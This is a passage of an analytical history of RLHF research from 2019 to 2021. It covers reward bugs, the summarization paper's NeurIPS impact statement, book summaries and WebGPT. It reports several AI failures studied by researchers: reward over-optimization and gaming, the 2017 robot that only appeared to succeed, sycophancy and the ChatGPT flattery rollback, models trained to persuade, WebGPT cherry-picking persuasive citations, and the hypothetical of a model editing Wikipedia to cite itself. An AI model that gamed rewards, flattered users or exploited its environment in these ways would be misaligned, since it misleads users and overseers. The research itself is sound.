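The instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was cheerful. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" calls the result "maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

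Toyota's factories have an Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line, and the authors suggest that a similar mechanism would have let any labeler halt the training. This is sensible, but it conflicts with their plan to collect labels in batches. Under that plan, nobody labels the model's outputs while it trains, so labelers wouldn't know when to stop it unless someone kept sending them samples.

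The paper does not draw a lesson about misuse, but the accident suggests that someone who wanted offensive text could have made the same change on purpose. The reward model had to learn to recognize such text to steer the language model away from it.

### "Practical and safe"

In the abstract, Ziegler and colleagues call reward learning for language "a key to making RL practical and safe for real-world tasks", mentioning the two benefits together. In the conclusion, they write that the work is important "both from a capability and safety perspective" and discuss each in its own paragraph.

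The paper's paragraph on capability argues that a model that learns only by imitating human text gets no practice at correcting mistakes in its own writing. Reinforcement learning could provide that practice, but automatic scores mislead it. The paper cites a finding by Paulus and colleagues that optimizing a summarizer for ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, can make the summaries worse. It describes dialogue as an especially good use for human feedback, because it is hard to say what a conversation is for without the person taking part in it, and because a long conversation gives a model trained by imitation more chances to drift into situations unlike those in its training data.

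The safety paragraph discusses methods that did not yet work at scale. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from copies of a model that handle its parts. In debate, two models argue and a person judges. Both methods, like the recursive reward modeling of Leike and colleagues, require people and models to exchange complex ideas, which people do in language. The authors concede that language models were unlikely to be ready for these methods in full, and describe their work as a step in that direction. In OpenAI's announcement, they add a more immediate reason for the work, that a reward learned from people can include criteria such as "don't lie".

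The capability argument is better supported than the safety argument. It is about the method itself, and the 77% win over the review classifier is direct evidence for it. It would also appeal to a developer with no interest in safety. The safety argument depends on future methods that the paper does not test. The closest the paper comes to a safety result is the accuracy of the copying model, which was accurate because it copied text instead of writing its own summaries. The paper also does not discuss whether the capability gain might reduce safety.

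As in 2017, the announcement emphasizes safety more than the paper does. It describes the goal as moving "safety techniques" closer to the general task of "machines talking to humans", while the paper's introduction cites a lack of datasets and poor automatic scores as the motivation.

### Other motives in the same year

Other researchers developed similar methods without mentioning alignment. Böhm, Gao and colleagues, at universities in Germany and Israel, started from the weakness of ROUGE in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019). They found that more than half of the summaries that scored well on ROUGE were not good according to human raters. They trained a reward model on existing ratings of 2,500 summaries and used it to train a summarizer. Five people then rated its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 out of 3 on average, against 2.27 for the better of two rival systems, even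 though its ROUGE scores were lower than those of most other recent systems. The training ratings came from crowd workers in an earlier study, so this small test avoided some of the circularity that worried Ziegler's team.

Böhm and colleagues wanted to produce summaries that people like. They hoped that learning rewards from human judgment could also "boost the performance of RL" in translation and dialogue. They did not give safety as a reason for the work.

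Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) mention safety in the first sentence of *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They wanted to use reinforcement learning in "safety-critical, real-world domains", and for that a chatbot has to learn from recorded conversations so that people can test it before release. They illustrate what can go wrong with a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after it began producing offensive messages. Safety here means decent behavior toward users, which is narrower than the long-term concern at OpenAI, and most of the paper is about performance.

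The two teams' technical work was closely related, and Ziegler's team credits Jaques and colleagues for the KL penalty. Without such a penalty, one of the Jaques team's chatbots learned to collect reward by asking a question in every turn, at maximum length and with little coherence. But the teams disagreed about where feedback should come from. Users of the Jaques team's chatbots rarely pressed the voting buttons, and a chatbot trained on those votes got lower ratings than one trained on the sentiment of users' replies, though the margins of error overlap. Jaques and colleagues concluded that explicit feedback does not scale. That may be true of volunteers, but OpenAI was paying people to compare texts.

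*Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), the next version of this work, gives more prominence to the risk of bad behavior. It opens with the question of how to learn from people without the risk that they teach a model "harmful chat behaviors". Two of its authors list Google as an affiliation, so the group had some connection to the large laboratories. Two projects cannot establish what was usual, but they show that a researcher in 2019 did not need a safety motive to train language models on human judgments.

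### What OpenAI released

Ziegler and colleagues published some of their human labels, along with code for the simpler setup in which people label only the original model's outputs. Their main experiments used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, but the code worked only with the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters, and they released tuned models only at that size. They did not explain why they limited the release to the smallest version.

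Caution is one possible explanation, since OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest model up, to leave time to study the risks of each size. But it had already published the untuned 774-million-parameter model in August, so caution could only have applied to the tuned version. A practical reason is at least as likely, because OpenAI notes in the code's instructions that it had tested the code only on the smallest model.

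Less than four weeks before the human-feedback paper came out, the company published *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the staged release, which warns that the flexibility of large language models raises concerns about misuse. Ziegler and colleagues do not cite the report or discuss misuse, lost jobs or competition between developers.

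## The summarization paper and the 2020 rule on impact statements

Early in 2020, a few months after Ziegler and colleagues' paper came out, the NeurIPS organizers announced that everyone submitting a paper that year would have to discuss its effects on society. Stiennon and colleagues submitted a second, much larger summarization study under this rule. Six of its nine authors had also worked on the 2019 paper, which does not mention misuse or lost jobs. Stiennon and colleagues were the first in this line of research to warn of both.

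### What the conference asked for

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required a statement of each paper's potential broader impact, including its ethical aspects and "future societal consequences", and told authors to discuss both good and bad outcomes. The statement did not count toward the eight-page limit, so a long one took no space from technical material. Authors whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply to them.

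NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) gave reviewers two ethics questions. One was whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact, which reviewers could answer with yes, no or only partially. The other was whether the research itself raised ethical concerns, for instance because it would reinforce unfair bias or because its main purpose was to cause harm. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues explain in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that a paper could be rejected for unethical research, but not for a poor impact statement alone.

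The chairs sent only 13 of the conference's more than 9,000 submissions to ethics advisers. They rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as discussing the risks more clearly or removing a dataset. Computational Complexity (2021), a blog about theoretical computer science, quotes the chairs calling the ethics review "a successful and important addition".

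Many authors doubted that anyone read their statements. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. More than three quarters of the submitters believed the statements had no influence on decisions, and the great majority had spent less than two hours on theirs. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The survey was small, online and voluntary, so these proportions are rough.

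The rule lasted one year. In 2021 new chairs replaced the separate statement with a checklist. One question was whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Authors could put that discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted toward the page limit. The chairs raised the limit by a page to make room for the discussion, though authors could use the extra page for other material.

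### A small model beats a larger one

Stiennon and colleagues started from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and trained them to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They collected 64,832 human comparisons, not many more than the 60,000 in the largest summarization run of 2019, and the main improvement was in how they collected them.

In 2019 the labelers had rewarded copying, and the researchers had noticed too late. This time the team sent comparisons out in large batches and checked the answers between training runs. New labelers received paid training, where they saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They could ask questions in a chat room or during office hours, and they were paid by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing. Before seeing the post or comparing two summaries, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed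 ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. On a test set, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

Labelers preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model to the human-written references 61% of the time. A supervised model ten times its size managed only 43%. These figures compare each model with the references, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives an estimate of how the two would do against each other:

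$$\ln\frac{0.61}{0.39} - \ln\frac{0.43}{0.57} \approx 0.45 + 0.28 = 0.73, \qquad \sigma(0.73) \approx 0.67.$$

If the formula held exactly, labelers would pick the small model's summary about two times in three. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model did even better. Labelers gave the top score of 7 to 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% of the reference summaries and 20% of those from a supervised model of the same size.

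Longer summaries can cover more of a post, and the feedback models had learned to write longer ones. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a model of the labelers' choices that included length, which amounts to

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(q_A - q_B + c\,\log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right),$$

where $q$ is the quality of each source of summaries, $\ell$ is the length of a summary and $c$ measures how much labelers favored length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term. The feedback models' scores against the references then fell by about 5 percentage points, which left the larger one at about 65%. Length accounted for roughly a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. The reward model probably encouraged the extra length. When labelers edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time,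 and the reward model only 63%.

A bigger weakness is that the supervised models learned from less human work. Both kinds of model were trained on the same Reddit summaries, but the feedback models also learned from thousands of hours of careful human comparisons. A fair test would have been to pay people to spend those hours writing excellent summaries and then train a supervised model on them, but the team judged this too expensive. The result shows that paying for comparisons improved the model a great deal, but not whether spending the same money on better examples would have improved it as much.

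The models also summarized news articles, though they had trained only on Reddit posts. The larger model scored 5.25 out of 7, close to the 5.4 of a model trained on news summaries, and its summaries were only a little over half as long. Simply copying the article's first three sentences still beat both, at 6.23. In 2019 OpenAI had disagreed with labelers who rejected the reference summaries. This time the researchers reviewed 143 comparisons between references and opening sentences and largely agreed with the labelers. The labelers had strongly preferred the opening sentences in 20 cases. The reference left out a key point in 13 of the 20 and included information that was not in the article in 10 of them. The news sites had written these references as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. Some of the labelers' odd choices in 2019 may therefore have been sensible reactions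 to bad references.

### Heavy optimization and its cost

Optimizing too hard against a reward model made the summaries worse. Optimizing for ROUGE, a word-overlap score, had the same problem. When the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality stopped improving sooner and at a much lower level than with a reward model. On summaries from models trained on human feedback, ROUGE agreed with labelers about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

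The team reports how far each policy had moved from its supervised starting point, measured by KL divergence. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy had moved 18 units, so on (geometric) average it was $e^{18}$, or about 66 million, times as likely as the supervised model to write the summaries it wrote. Over a 40-token summary, that is a factor of about 1.6 per token. By comparison, picking the best of 512 samples moves a model 5.2 units, and the paper illustrates over-optimization with samples from a policy that had moved 250.

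Training the larger model with reinforcement learning for *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to 32 graphics processors running for ten days. In NeurIPS's record of the paper's reviews, one reviewer complained that such a system was out of reach for many researchers and guessed that the team had repeated the training many times during development.

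These results are relevant to Leike and colleagues' demand that aligned training be economical. Human feedback made training much more expensive, but it let a small model beat one ten times its size. Because a small model costs much less to run, a company with enough users could recover the training cost. Stiennon and colleagues do not make this argument, though it would matter to anyone who wanted to sell access to a model.

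### The impact statement, claim by claim

The paper's broader-impact statement is about 550 words long. The average that year was 169 words, according to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), which collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 190 of the 550 words cover benefits, and about 320 cover risks and the precautions they require.

Stiennon and colleagues begin by describing their techniques as "generic" and useful for any task where people can judge a model's output. Elsewhere they list dialogue, translation, question answering, speech synthesis and music as possible uses. Their experiments cover only summaries, so the broader claim was a forecast in 2020, and it proved right about dialogue in particular. Such a broad claim also makes the later warnings more serious, since a technique that works for any task people can judge will work for harmful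 tasks too.

The short-term benefit expected in "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" is that applications will stop optimizing crude measures of success. Its example is YouTube recommendations, which promote clickbait because the system optimizes a poor proxy for what its designers want. Learning from human preferences directly could bring such applications closer to "human well-being". The argument moves quickly from what the designer wants to what is good for the user. A company may be happy with clickbait if it sells advertising, and training on human judgments will help only if the company asks people to judge the right thing. Asking people which video they would click on will get different answers from asking which video they were glad they watched.

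The authors expect safety to get harder in the long term as systems become more capable, because mistakes will be harder to spot and have worse consequences. They contrast a wrong summary, which anyone can check against the article, with driving, where they think imitating people may be much less safe than optimizing for what people prefer. They call their techniques "promising steps" toward reducing such risks. The experiments offer some support, since the feedback models scored higher than the supervised ones on accuracy and the reward model nearly always detected when someone had swapped the roles of two people in a summary. But none of the experiments used a task where people cannot easily spot mistakes, which is the situation the long-term argument is about. The over-optimization result is a reason for caution on such tasks, because the researchers relied on people noticing that the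 summaries were getting worse.

The authors then warn that malicious actors could use the techniques to train models that persuade people and manipulate their beliefs, make people dependent on the technology, or produce large amounts of toxic content aimed at particular individuals. They bluntly add that there are "few obvious solutions". The risk follows from how the method works, because a propagandist could keep the whole procedure and ask labelers which of two texts changed their minds. In 2020, the need for hundreds of GPU-days and thousands of hours of labeling would have kept most individuals from doing this, but a government or a large company could have afforded it.

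"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" says that deciding what makes a good summary is fairly straightforward, but that people will disagree about harder tasks. For those tasks, it says that researchers' own labels are probably the wrong "gold standard", and that people from the groups a model affects should help define good behavior and work as labelers. In this project, the researchers defined a good summary by their own judgments and kept only labelers who agreed with them often enough. This is reasonable for Reddit summaries, but following the paper's recommendation on harder tasks would require a different process from the one that had worked so well.

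The summarization paper reports a voluntary survey of its labelers. Of the 21 who answered, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and most had a university degree. The sample is too small to show much about the whole workforce.

The team also warns that the models can write offensive or biased summaries, because the data comes from Reddit posts, which get little moderation and often contain offensive or prejudiced material. The team had filtered out some posts on graphic sex and suicide, and about two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships. They recommend thoroughly studying possible harms before putting the models into products. They released code for running the 1.3-billion-parameter models, along with a model card, a short document that describes a model and its limits.

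In the last paragraph, the authors write that by helping machines do what only people could do before, "we are increasing the likelihood of many jobs being automated", which could lead to significant job loss. Without suitable policies, they expect large-scale unemployment to do serious harm to society. They take responsibility for a share of the effect, which is unusual, but they do not say which jobs would be automated, how many, or how soon. The paper's most relevant evidence is that labelers preferred its models' summaries to those that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Those users were unpaid, so the result is weak evidence about professional writers.

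Neither the statement nor the rest of the main text mentions competition between developers. The authors discuss what their method costs, but not whether it might make AI products more profitable and so lead companies to rush. Leike and colleagues had briefly mentioned such competition in 2018.

Stiennon and colleagues posted the paper in September 2020 and revised it that October and again in February 2022. The impact statement in the 2022 revision matches the conference version word for word, but a nearby passage on limitations changed. In the conference version, the team wrote that they could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human writing for the supervised models. In the revision, they stated the consequence more plainly, writing that these models had "seen strictly less human data" than the ones trained on feedback.

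### Whether the rule drew out the admissions

Comparing the 2019 and 2020 papers suggests that the rule changed what researchers discussed. Much the same people at the same company wrote both papers, which share a method and a task, but only the 2020 paper, submitted to a conference that required an impact statement, discusses misuse and jobs. That paper gives its safety motivation in the introduction, where authors choose what to emphasize, but it warns about manipulation, dependence and unemployment only in the section the rule required. The first reviewer's comments mention a broader-impacts section, so it was already in the version the team submitted in June.

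But other things also changed between the two papers. In 2019 the models mostly copied sentences, so a warning about job losses would have seemed out of place. By 2020 their summaries were beating human-written references. Any of the three new authors might have pushed for the discussion. OpenAI was also paying more attention to the subject. It had published its report on the risks of GPT-2 before any conference required one, and in 2020 its GPT-3 paper, which shares four authors with the summarization paper, had the longest impact statement at NeurIPS, at 4,337 words. With only one paper before the rule and one after it, the comparison can't separate the rule's effect from the effects of these other changes.

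The other statements from that year provide a better check, because every author faced the same rule. Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 of them and sorted the effects by theme. Ashurst and colleagues report the results:

| Theme | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Bias | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Interpretability | 10% |
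| Labor | 6% |

Only about 18 of the 300 statements discussed labor. If the rule alone had led authors to acknowledge possible job losses, many more would have done so, although plenty of the papers were theoretical and had no obvious link to jobs. Stiennon and colleagues must have supplied much of the motivation themselves. The rule most likely gave them a place to write down worries they already had, and a reason to do it in that paper.

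Ashurst and colleagues' analysis of all 1,898 statements suggests that most authors did less. About 10% effectively declined to write one, and among theory papers the share was a quarter. Words related to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words related to "negative" 3.6 times. The researchers call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without using any such word. Statements in language papers averaged 223 words, excluding GPT-3's, so the summarization paper's was long even for its field.

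Prunkl and colleagues worked out what was likely to go wrong by comparing the rule with older systems, such as ethics boards for research on people, rather than by studying a sample of statements. In one of their examples, nanoscience researchers in a funding competition had to list the risks of their projects. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. Drawing on this work, Ashurst and colleagues suggest that researchers may have an incentive to name risks that do not threaten their own interests or their employer's. That incentive might help explain why an OpenAI team wrote about malicious outsiders and unemployment but not about competition between AI companies. It is also possible that the team never thought of competition, or considered it a matter for the company rather than for a paper about summaries.

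One of Prunkl's co-authors was Jan Leike, who had led the 2018 research agenda but did not work on the summarization paper. He also helped write an unofficial guide to the new statements. So some of the people developing RLHF were thinking about how researchers should disclose harms, as well as writing their own disclosures.

In their published reviews, the four reviewers paid little attention to what Stiennon's team disclosed. One asked the team to separate the paper's broader impacts from those of earlier work, and none commented on the harms themselves. The published reviews omit the answers to the two ethics questions, so some reviewers may have considered the matter and been satisfied. In their published summary, the chairs weighed the paper's lack of technical novelty against its strong results and useful dataset.

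### Persuasion since 2020

Evidence from 2025 bears on three of the statement's warnings, about persuasion, dependence and jobs. Chatbots get their abilities from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and several kinds of reinforcement learning, so it is often hard to tell how much RLHF contributed to a given effect.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested political persuasion by chatbots on almost 77,000 people. They found that training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive. One method used a reward model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies, which is best-of-n sampling with persuasion as the goal. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The study is good evidence for the 2020 claim that the technique could be used to build a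 more persuasive model, but it does not show how often malicious actors have done so.

### Dependence

Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily, suggests how human feedback could encourage dependence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported two experiments with about 1,600 people. After talking to a flattering model about a personal conflict, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that model again. If labelers or users judge answers the same way, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score flattery highly.

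Something like this happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Human feedback was therefore probably part of the cause.

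Stiennon and colleagues described dependence as something a malicious actor might create on purpose. The ChatGPT case suggests that a company can move toward creating it by accident, just by training on what its users like. The 2020 statement hints at this with its example of YouTube and clickbait, but it presents learning from human preferences as the solution to that problem.

### Jobs

The authors claimed only that their work made automation more likely and that significant job loss might follow. The first claim is plausible, since RLHF helped turn language models into assistants that companies can put to work. The large-scale unemployment they worried about had not arrived in the United States by the end of 2025, and the unemployment rate stayed below 5% that year. A national rate can hide losses in particular occupations, and it can't show how much of any effect is due to RLHF. A customer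 service chatbot, for example, needs both the knowledge it gained in pretraining and the training that made it polite and helpful, and employment statistics can't separate the effects of the two.

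## WebGPT and book summaries, 2021

In 2021 two teams at OpenAI moved from Reddit posts to tasks that labelers could not easily judge. One team trained a model to summarize whole novels, which labelers had no time to read. The other trained WebGPT to answer questions, and labelers could not check its answers without doing their own research. To make checking easier, the first team had its model summarize each part of the book, and the second had WebGPT quote web pages.

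### Whole books, one passage at a time

Wu and colleagues cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens and had a GPT-3 model summarize each one in at most 128 tokens. The model then summarized those summaries, 10 to 13 at a time, and repeated the process until one remained. A 100,000-word novel has roughly 220 passages, whose summaries are condensed into about 20, then three, then one. Labelers compared summaries of short texts, so they never had to read the whole book. The team estimated that each judgment on a whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

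For the final test, labelers did read the books, which were 40 of the most popular of 2020. They gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, which some human summaries also received. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than people's, and they often read like lists of events. The model also made mistakes because it processed so little text at once. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal.

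Leike and colleagues had left open whether mistakes at one level would grow at the next when models help people judge. The mistakes did grow in the book project, where whole-book summaries scored well below summaries of individual parts and training on every level worked no better than training on the lowest two.

The project also included a small version of a test that Stiennon's team could not afford, which pitted training on comparisons against training on good written examples. Wu's team had the same labelers produce both for single passages. A model trained on 5,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons roughly matched one trained on 10,000 examples. At twice that scale, the model trained with comparisons was clearly better. Each comparison also took a third as long as writing an example. So once a model can imitate fairly well, an hour of comparing improves it more than an hour of writing.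 This helps meet Leike and colleagues' requirement that aligned training be economical, at least in human labor.

Wu and colleagues add to the 2020 warnings about misuse and job loss. They write that breaking tasks into parts "amplifies both the potential benefits and the risks", because people can now give feedback on more difficult work. If companies can automate whatever people can judge, then helping people judge more puts more jobs at risk and widens the range of harmful tasks someone could train a model to do. They also repeat the 2020 paper's concern about who defines good behavior, asking "what or who should we align our models to?", and advise against using their own model wherever accuracy matters.

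### Teaching GPT-3 to search and quote

Nakano and colleagues published WebGPT in December 2021. They write in the introduction that systems answering questions at length could become "one of the main ways people learn about the world". Most of their questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

The model received a text version of a browser window and replied with a command. It could search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, scroll, look for a phrase on the page, or quote a passage. It had no memory of earlier steps beyond a short summary in each prompt. After collecting quotations, it wrote an answer with numbered references to them. The software blocked Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora so that the model could not copy answers from them.

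Contractors used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions themselves, spending around 15 minutes on each. They also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, at around 10 minutes per pair. The work took roughly 5,000 hours in total, a thousand times the human labor behind one of the Atari agents of 2017. The busiest five of the 56 contractors provided about half the data.

The best system used the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, and best-of-64 sampling. Labelers preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

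The 56% matters because a model that only imitates its demonstrators should not be expected to beat them. But it comes from the same labeling procedure used to train the reward model, and Ziegler and colleagues had called that kind of evaluation perilous. For the Reddit comparison, which also favored WebGPT, Nakano's team avoided much of this circularity by hiring new contractors, giving them only brief instructions and removing the references from WebGPT's answers. The team still trusts this result less than the 56%, because Reddit users often put little effort into their answers and write in a recognizably different style.

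WebGPT was also tested on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions written to draw out popular misconceptions. 75% of its answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative. Another 21% were true but unhelpful, like "I have no comment". An error in shortening the answers left about 3% of them empty across the three model sizes, and these counted as true. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on both measures and worse than people.

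### Why choosing among 64 answers worked better

Nakano and colleagues used the reward model in two ways, and the simpler one won. Labelers preferred best-of-64 sampling to the purely imitative model 68% of the time. They preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning to the same imitative model only 58% of the time. In the reward-score units of the Bradley-Terry formula, these are gains of

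$$\ln\frac{0.68}{0.32} \approx 0.75 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{0.58}{0.42} \approx 0.32.$$

The WebGPT paper suggests several reasons why best-of-n sampling outperformed reinforcement learning. Making many attempts uses more computing power on each question, which may help by itself. Because the web is unpredictable, a single attempt may end up with poor search results. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more sites, and the reward model can then determine which visits were worthwhile. Best-of-n sampling also avoids the careful tuning that reinforcement learning needs.

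The other reason is over-optimization. Most of the reward model's training data came from imitative models and best-of-n sampling, so its scores were probably less reliable on text from a model trained with reinforcement learning. The KL divergences fit this explanation. Choosing the best of $n$ answers moves a model by at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ units of KL divergence, or about 3.2 for 64 answers. Reinforcement learning moved the largest model about 12 units and produced less than half the gain. This isn't proof, because the two methods change a model in different ways and the team did not run experiments to separate the four reasons.

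Combining the methods added little. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves less to choose from.

The winning method, best-of-64 sampling, has a practical disadvantage because the model must write 64 answers to every question. Reinforcement learning needs extra computing only once, during training. Nakano's team found that a moderate number of samples makes the best use of a given amount of computing, about four for their smallest model and 64 for their largest. They still saw some use for reinforcement learning when a developer has only enough computing for one answer per question, as in many commercial products.

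They also report that tuning the imitative model more carefully "closed much of the gap" they had first seen between it and reinforcement learning. This is a reason for some caution about similar comparisons elsewhere, since researchers may be tempted to tune only the new method and not the old one.

### Judging support instead of truth

Nakano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false statement. Imitative falsehoods are those that training encourages, such as misconceptions that a model picks up from human text, and they would persist even with unlimited data and computing power. Non-imitative falsehoods happen when a model fails to do what its training rewards. They include most hallucinations, which are false statements that look plausible at a glance.

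Results on TruthfulQA are fairly direct evidence that WebGPT produced fewer imitative falsehoods than GPT-3. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself and annoy people. But WebGPT was not reliable, and it answered a question about dreams and wishes by stating that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

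The evidence on hallucinations is weaker. The researchers believe WebGPT produced fewer of them than GPT-3, but they did not test this directly because labelers had trouble spotting the subtle ones. They base their belief on earlier research, which found that looking things up reduces hallucination, and on WebGPT's accuracy, which was about the same as its demonstrators'.

WebGPT gives references because of this difficulty. Labelers judged whether a claim was supported, either by a reliable reference or by common knowledge, rather than whether it was true. Support is easier to judge and leaves less room for disagreement. References also let users follow up sources themselves. DeepMind's GopherCite, from 2022, similarly backs its answers with quotations.

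An answer can have good support and still be wrong if the model quotes the one page that agrees with it and ignores ten that don't. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure encourages models to cherry-pick references that labelers will find convincing. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. OpenAI's announcement also concedes that citations will eventually "not be enough" to evaluate accuracy, since a sufficiently capable model would choose its sources to persuade. The problem is similar to the one with the 2017 robot that only appeared to grasp an object. The researchers hope that debate between models will help.

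The WebGPT researchers also wrote the criteria for which sources are reliable, and the contractors applied them. Nakano and colleagues describe these as difficult judgment calls and do not expect everyone to agree with them. OpenAI's announcement gives examples, such as which claims are too obvious to need a source and how to weigh accuracy against coherence. The choices probably had little effect in 2021, because the model still made basic errors and did not learn much of the nuance. The team expected them to matter more as AI improves, and wanted researchers from other disciplines to help write the criteria. A few researchers and five busy contractors would be a very small group to decide what counts as a good source if such systems become a main source of knowledge.

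### Answers that look more reliable than they are

The harm from false answers depends on how many there are and how many people believe them. WebGPT makes fewer false statements than GPT-3, but Nakano and colleagues warn that people might be more likely to believe the ones it does make. Its answers look more authoritative, partly because of the citations, and people tend to trust automated systems too readily (automation bias). The team therefore saw a risk of overreliance, especially on unfamiliar kinds of question, where WebGPT can make more mistakes than people do.

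This could cancel out the gain in accuracy. Suppose a model's false answers fall from 30% to 20% of the total, but citations raise the share of these that readers accept from 50% to 80%. Readers would then accept a false answer to 16% of questions, up from 15%.

Later evidence supports part of the warning. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate how much they trusted the replies. GPT-4 wrote the replies, and the researchers' software attached no links, one link or five. Some participants got links to relevant pages, while others got links that the software picked at random from those it had found for other people's questions.

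Participants trusted answers with links more than answers without them. Random links also raised trust, but less than relevant ones did, and five links raised it no more than one. Participants checked the links on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%.

So citations can make an answer more believable without supporting it, as the WebGPT team feared. The low rate of checking also weakens one of the benefits they claimed, that users can easily follow up on sources. But Ding and colleagues measured what people said about their trust, not whether they acted on wrong answers. The participants also earned two dollars for asking whatever came to mind, so they had little reason to check, whereas someone looking up a drug dose might be more careful.

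Those who checked trusted the answers less. Ding's team takes this as a sign that doubt leads people to check, but finding a bad source could just as well cause the doubt.

Nakano and colleagues also expected WebGPT to reinforce existing beliefs. It inherits GPT-3's biases, which influence what it searches for and quotes, and it assembles its answers from views already on the web. Its tendency to accept a question's assumptions could also confirm users in their mistakes. To test this, the team took 20 conspiracy theories and common misconceptions and wrote a skeptical, a neutral and a believing question about each. Believing questions, such as why the government faked the moon landing, seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, though the team calls this only suggestive because there were just 60 questions. The models refuted the false beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and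 larger models did so more.

In another small test, the researchers collected 64 answers to the question "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture. To address bias, they suggest better base models, better training objectives and limits on who can use the system.

### Search companies, publishers and rival laboratories

The discussion in "WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" is almost entirely about whether answers are true and how they affect readers. The paper does not discuss effects on search companies, publishers or rival laboratories, and it does not repeat the earlier papers' warnings about malicious actors and lost jobs. Bing appears only as a component, to which the team "outsource" finding documents.

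The omission of publishers is the most surprising, given the introduction. A system like WebGPT reads a page, quotes the useful part and gives the user a finished answer, so the user has less reason to visit the page. If many people came to learn about the world this way, websites that depend on advertising would lose income, and some would presumably stop producing the material that the system quotes. The WebGPT paper does note that the system builds its answers from existing sources, but it makes this point in discussing bias.

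In July 2021, five months before the WebGPT paper, researchers at Facebook described a chatbot that writes its own search queries, so laboratories were already working on the same idea in parallel. The WebGPT paper does not cite the Facebook work, and it does not show whether the OpenAI team felt any pressure from it.

### Live access to the web

WebGPT used the live web both during and after training. Nakano and colleagues warn, for example, that a model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit as a reliable-looking source. If the model tried this by chance and the answer scored well, reinforcement learning would make the behavior more common, even without a human demonstration.

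The WebGPT paper judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low, because the software let the model only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. The model therefore could not edit anything directly, and GPT-3 seemed far too weak to get around those limits. OpenAI's announcement adds that even following a link can have side effects, but that the model did not appear "anywhere near capable enough" to exploit them dangerously.

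The restrictions on the software work only as long as the model can't break them, so both reasons become weaker as models improve. The team rightly concluded that "as the capabilities of models increase, so should the burden of proof of safety" for web access, including during training. They also recommend tripwire tests, which would catch a model early if it exploited its environment. They do not specify how much proof would be enough, who should assess it, or what a developer should do without it. This was a research team's opinion, not a company rule, although OpenAI announced at the time that it was working on internal safeguards.

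OpenAI later gave its products much more freedom than WebGPT had. Its ChatGPT agent can operate a computer, and a member of the development team traced the project to 2017 research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

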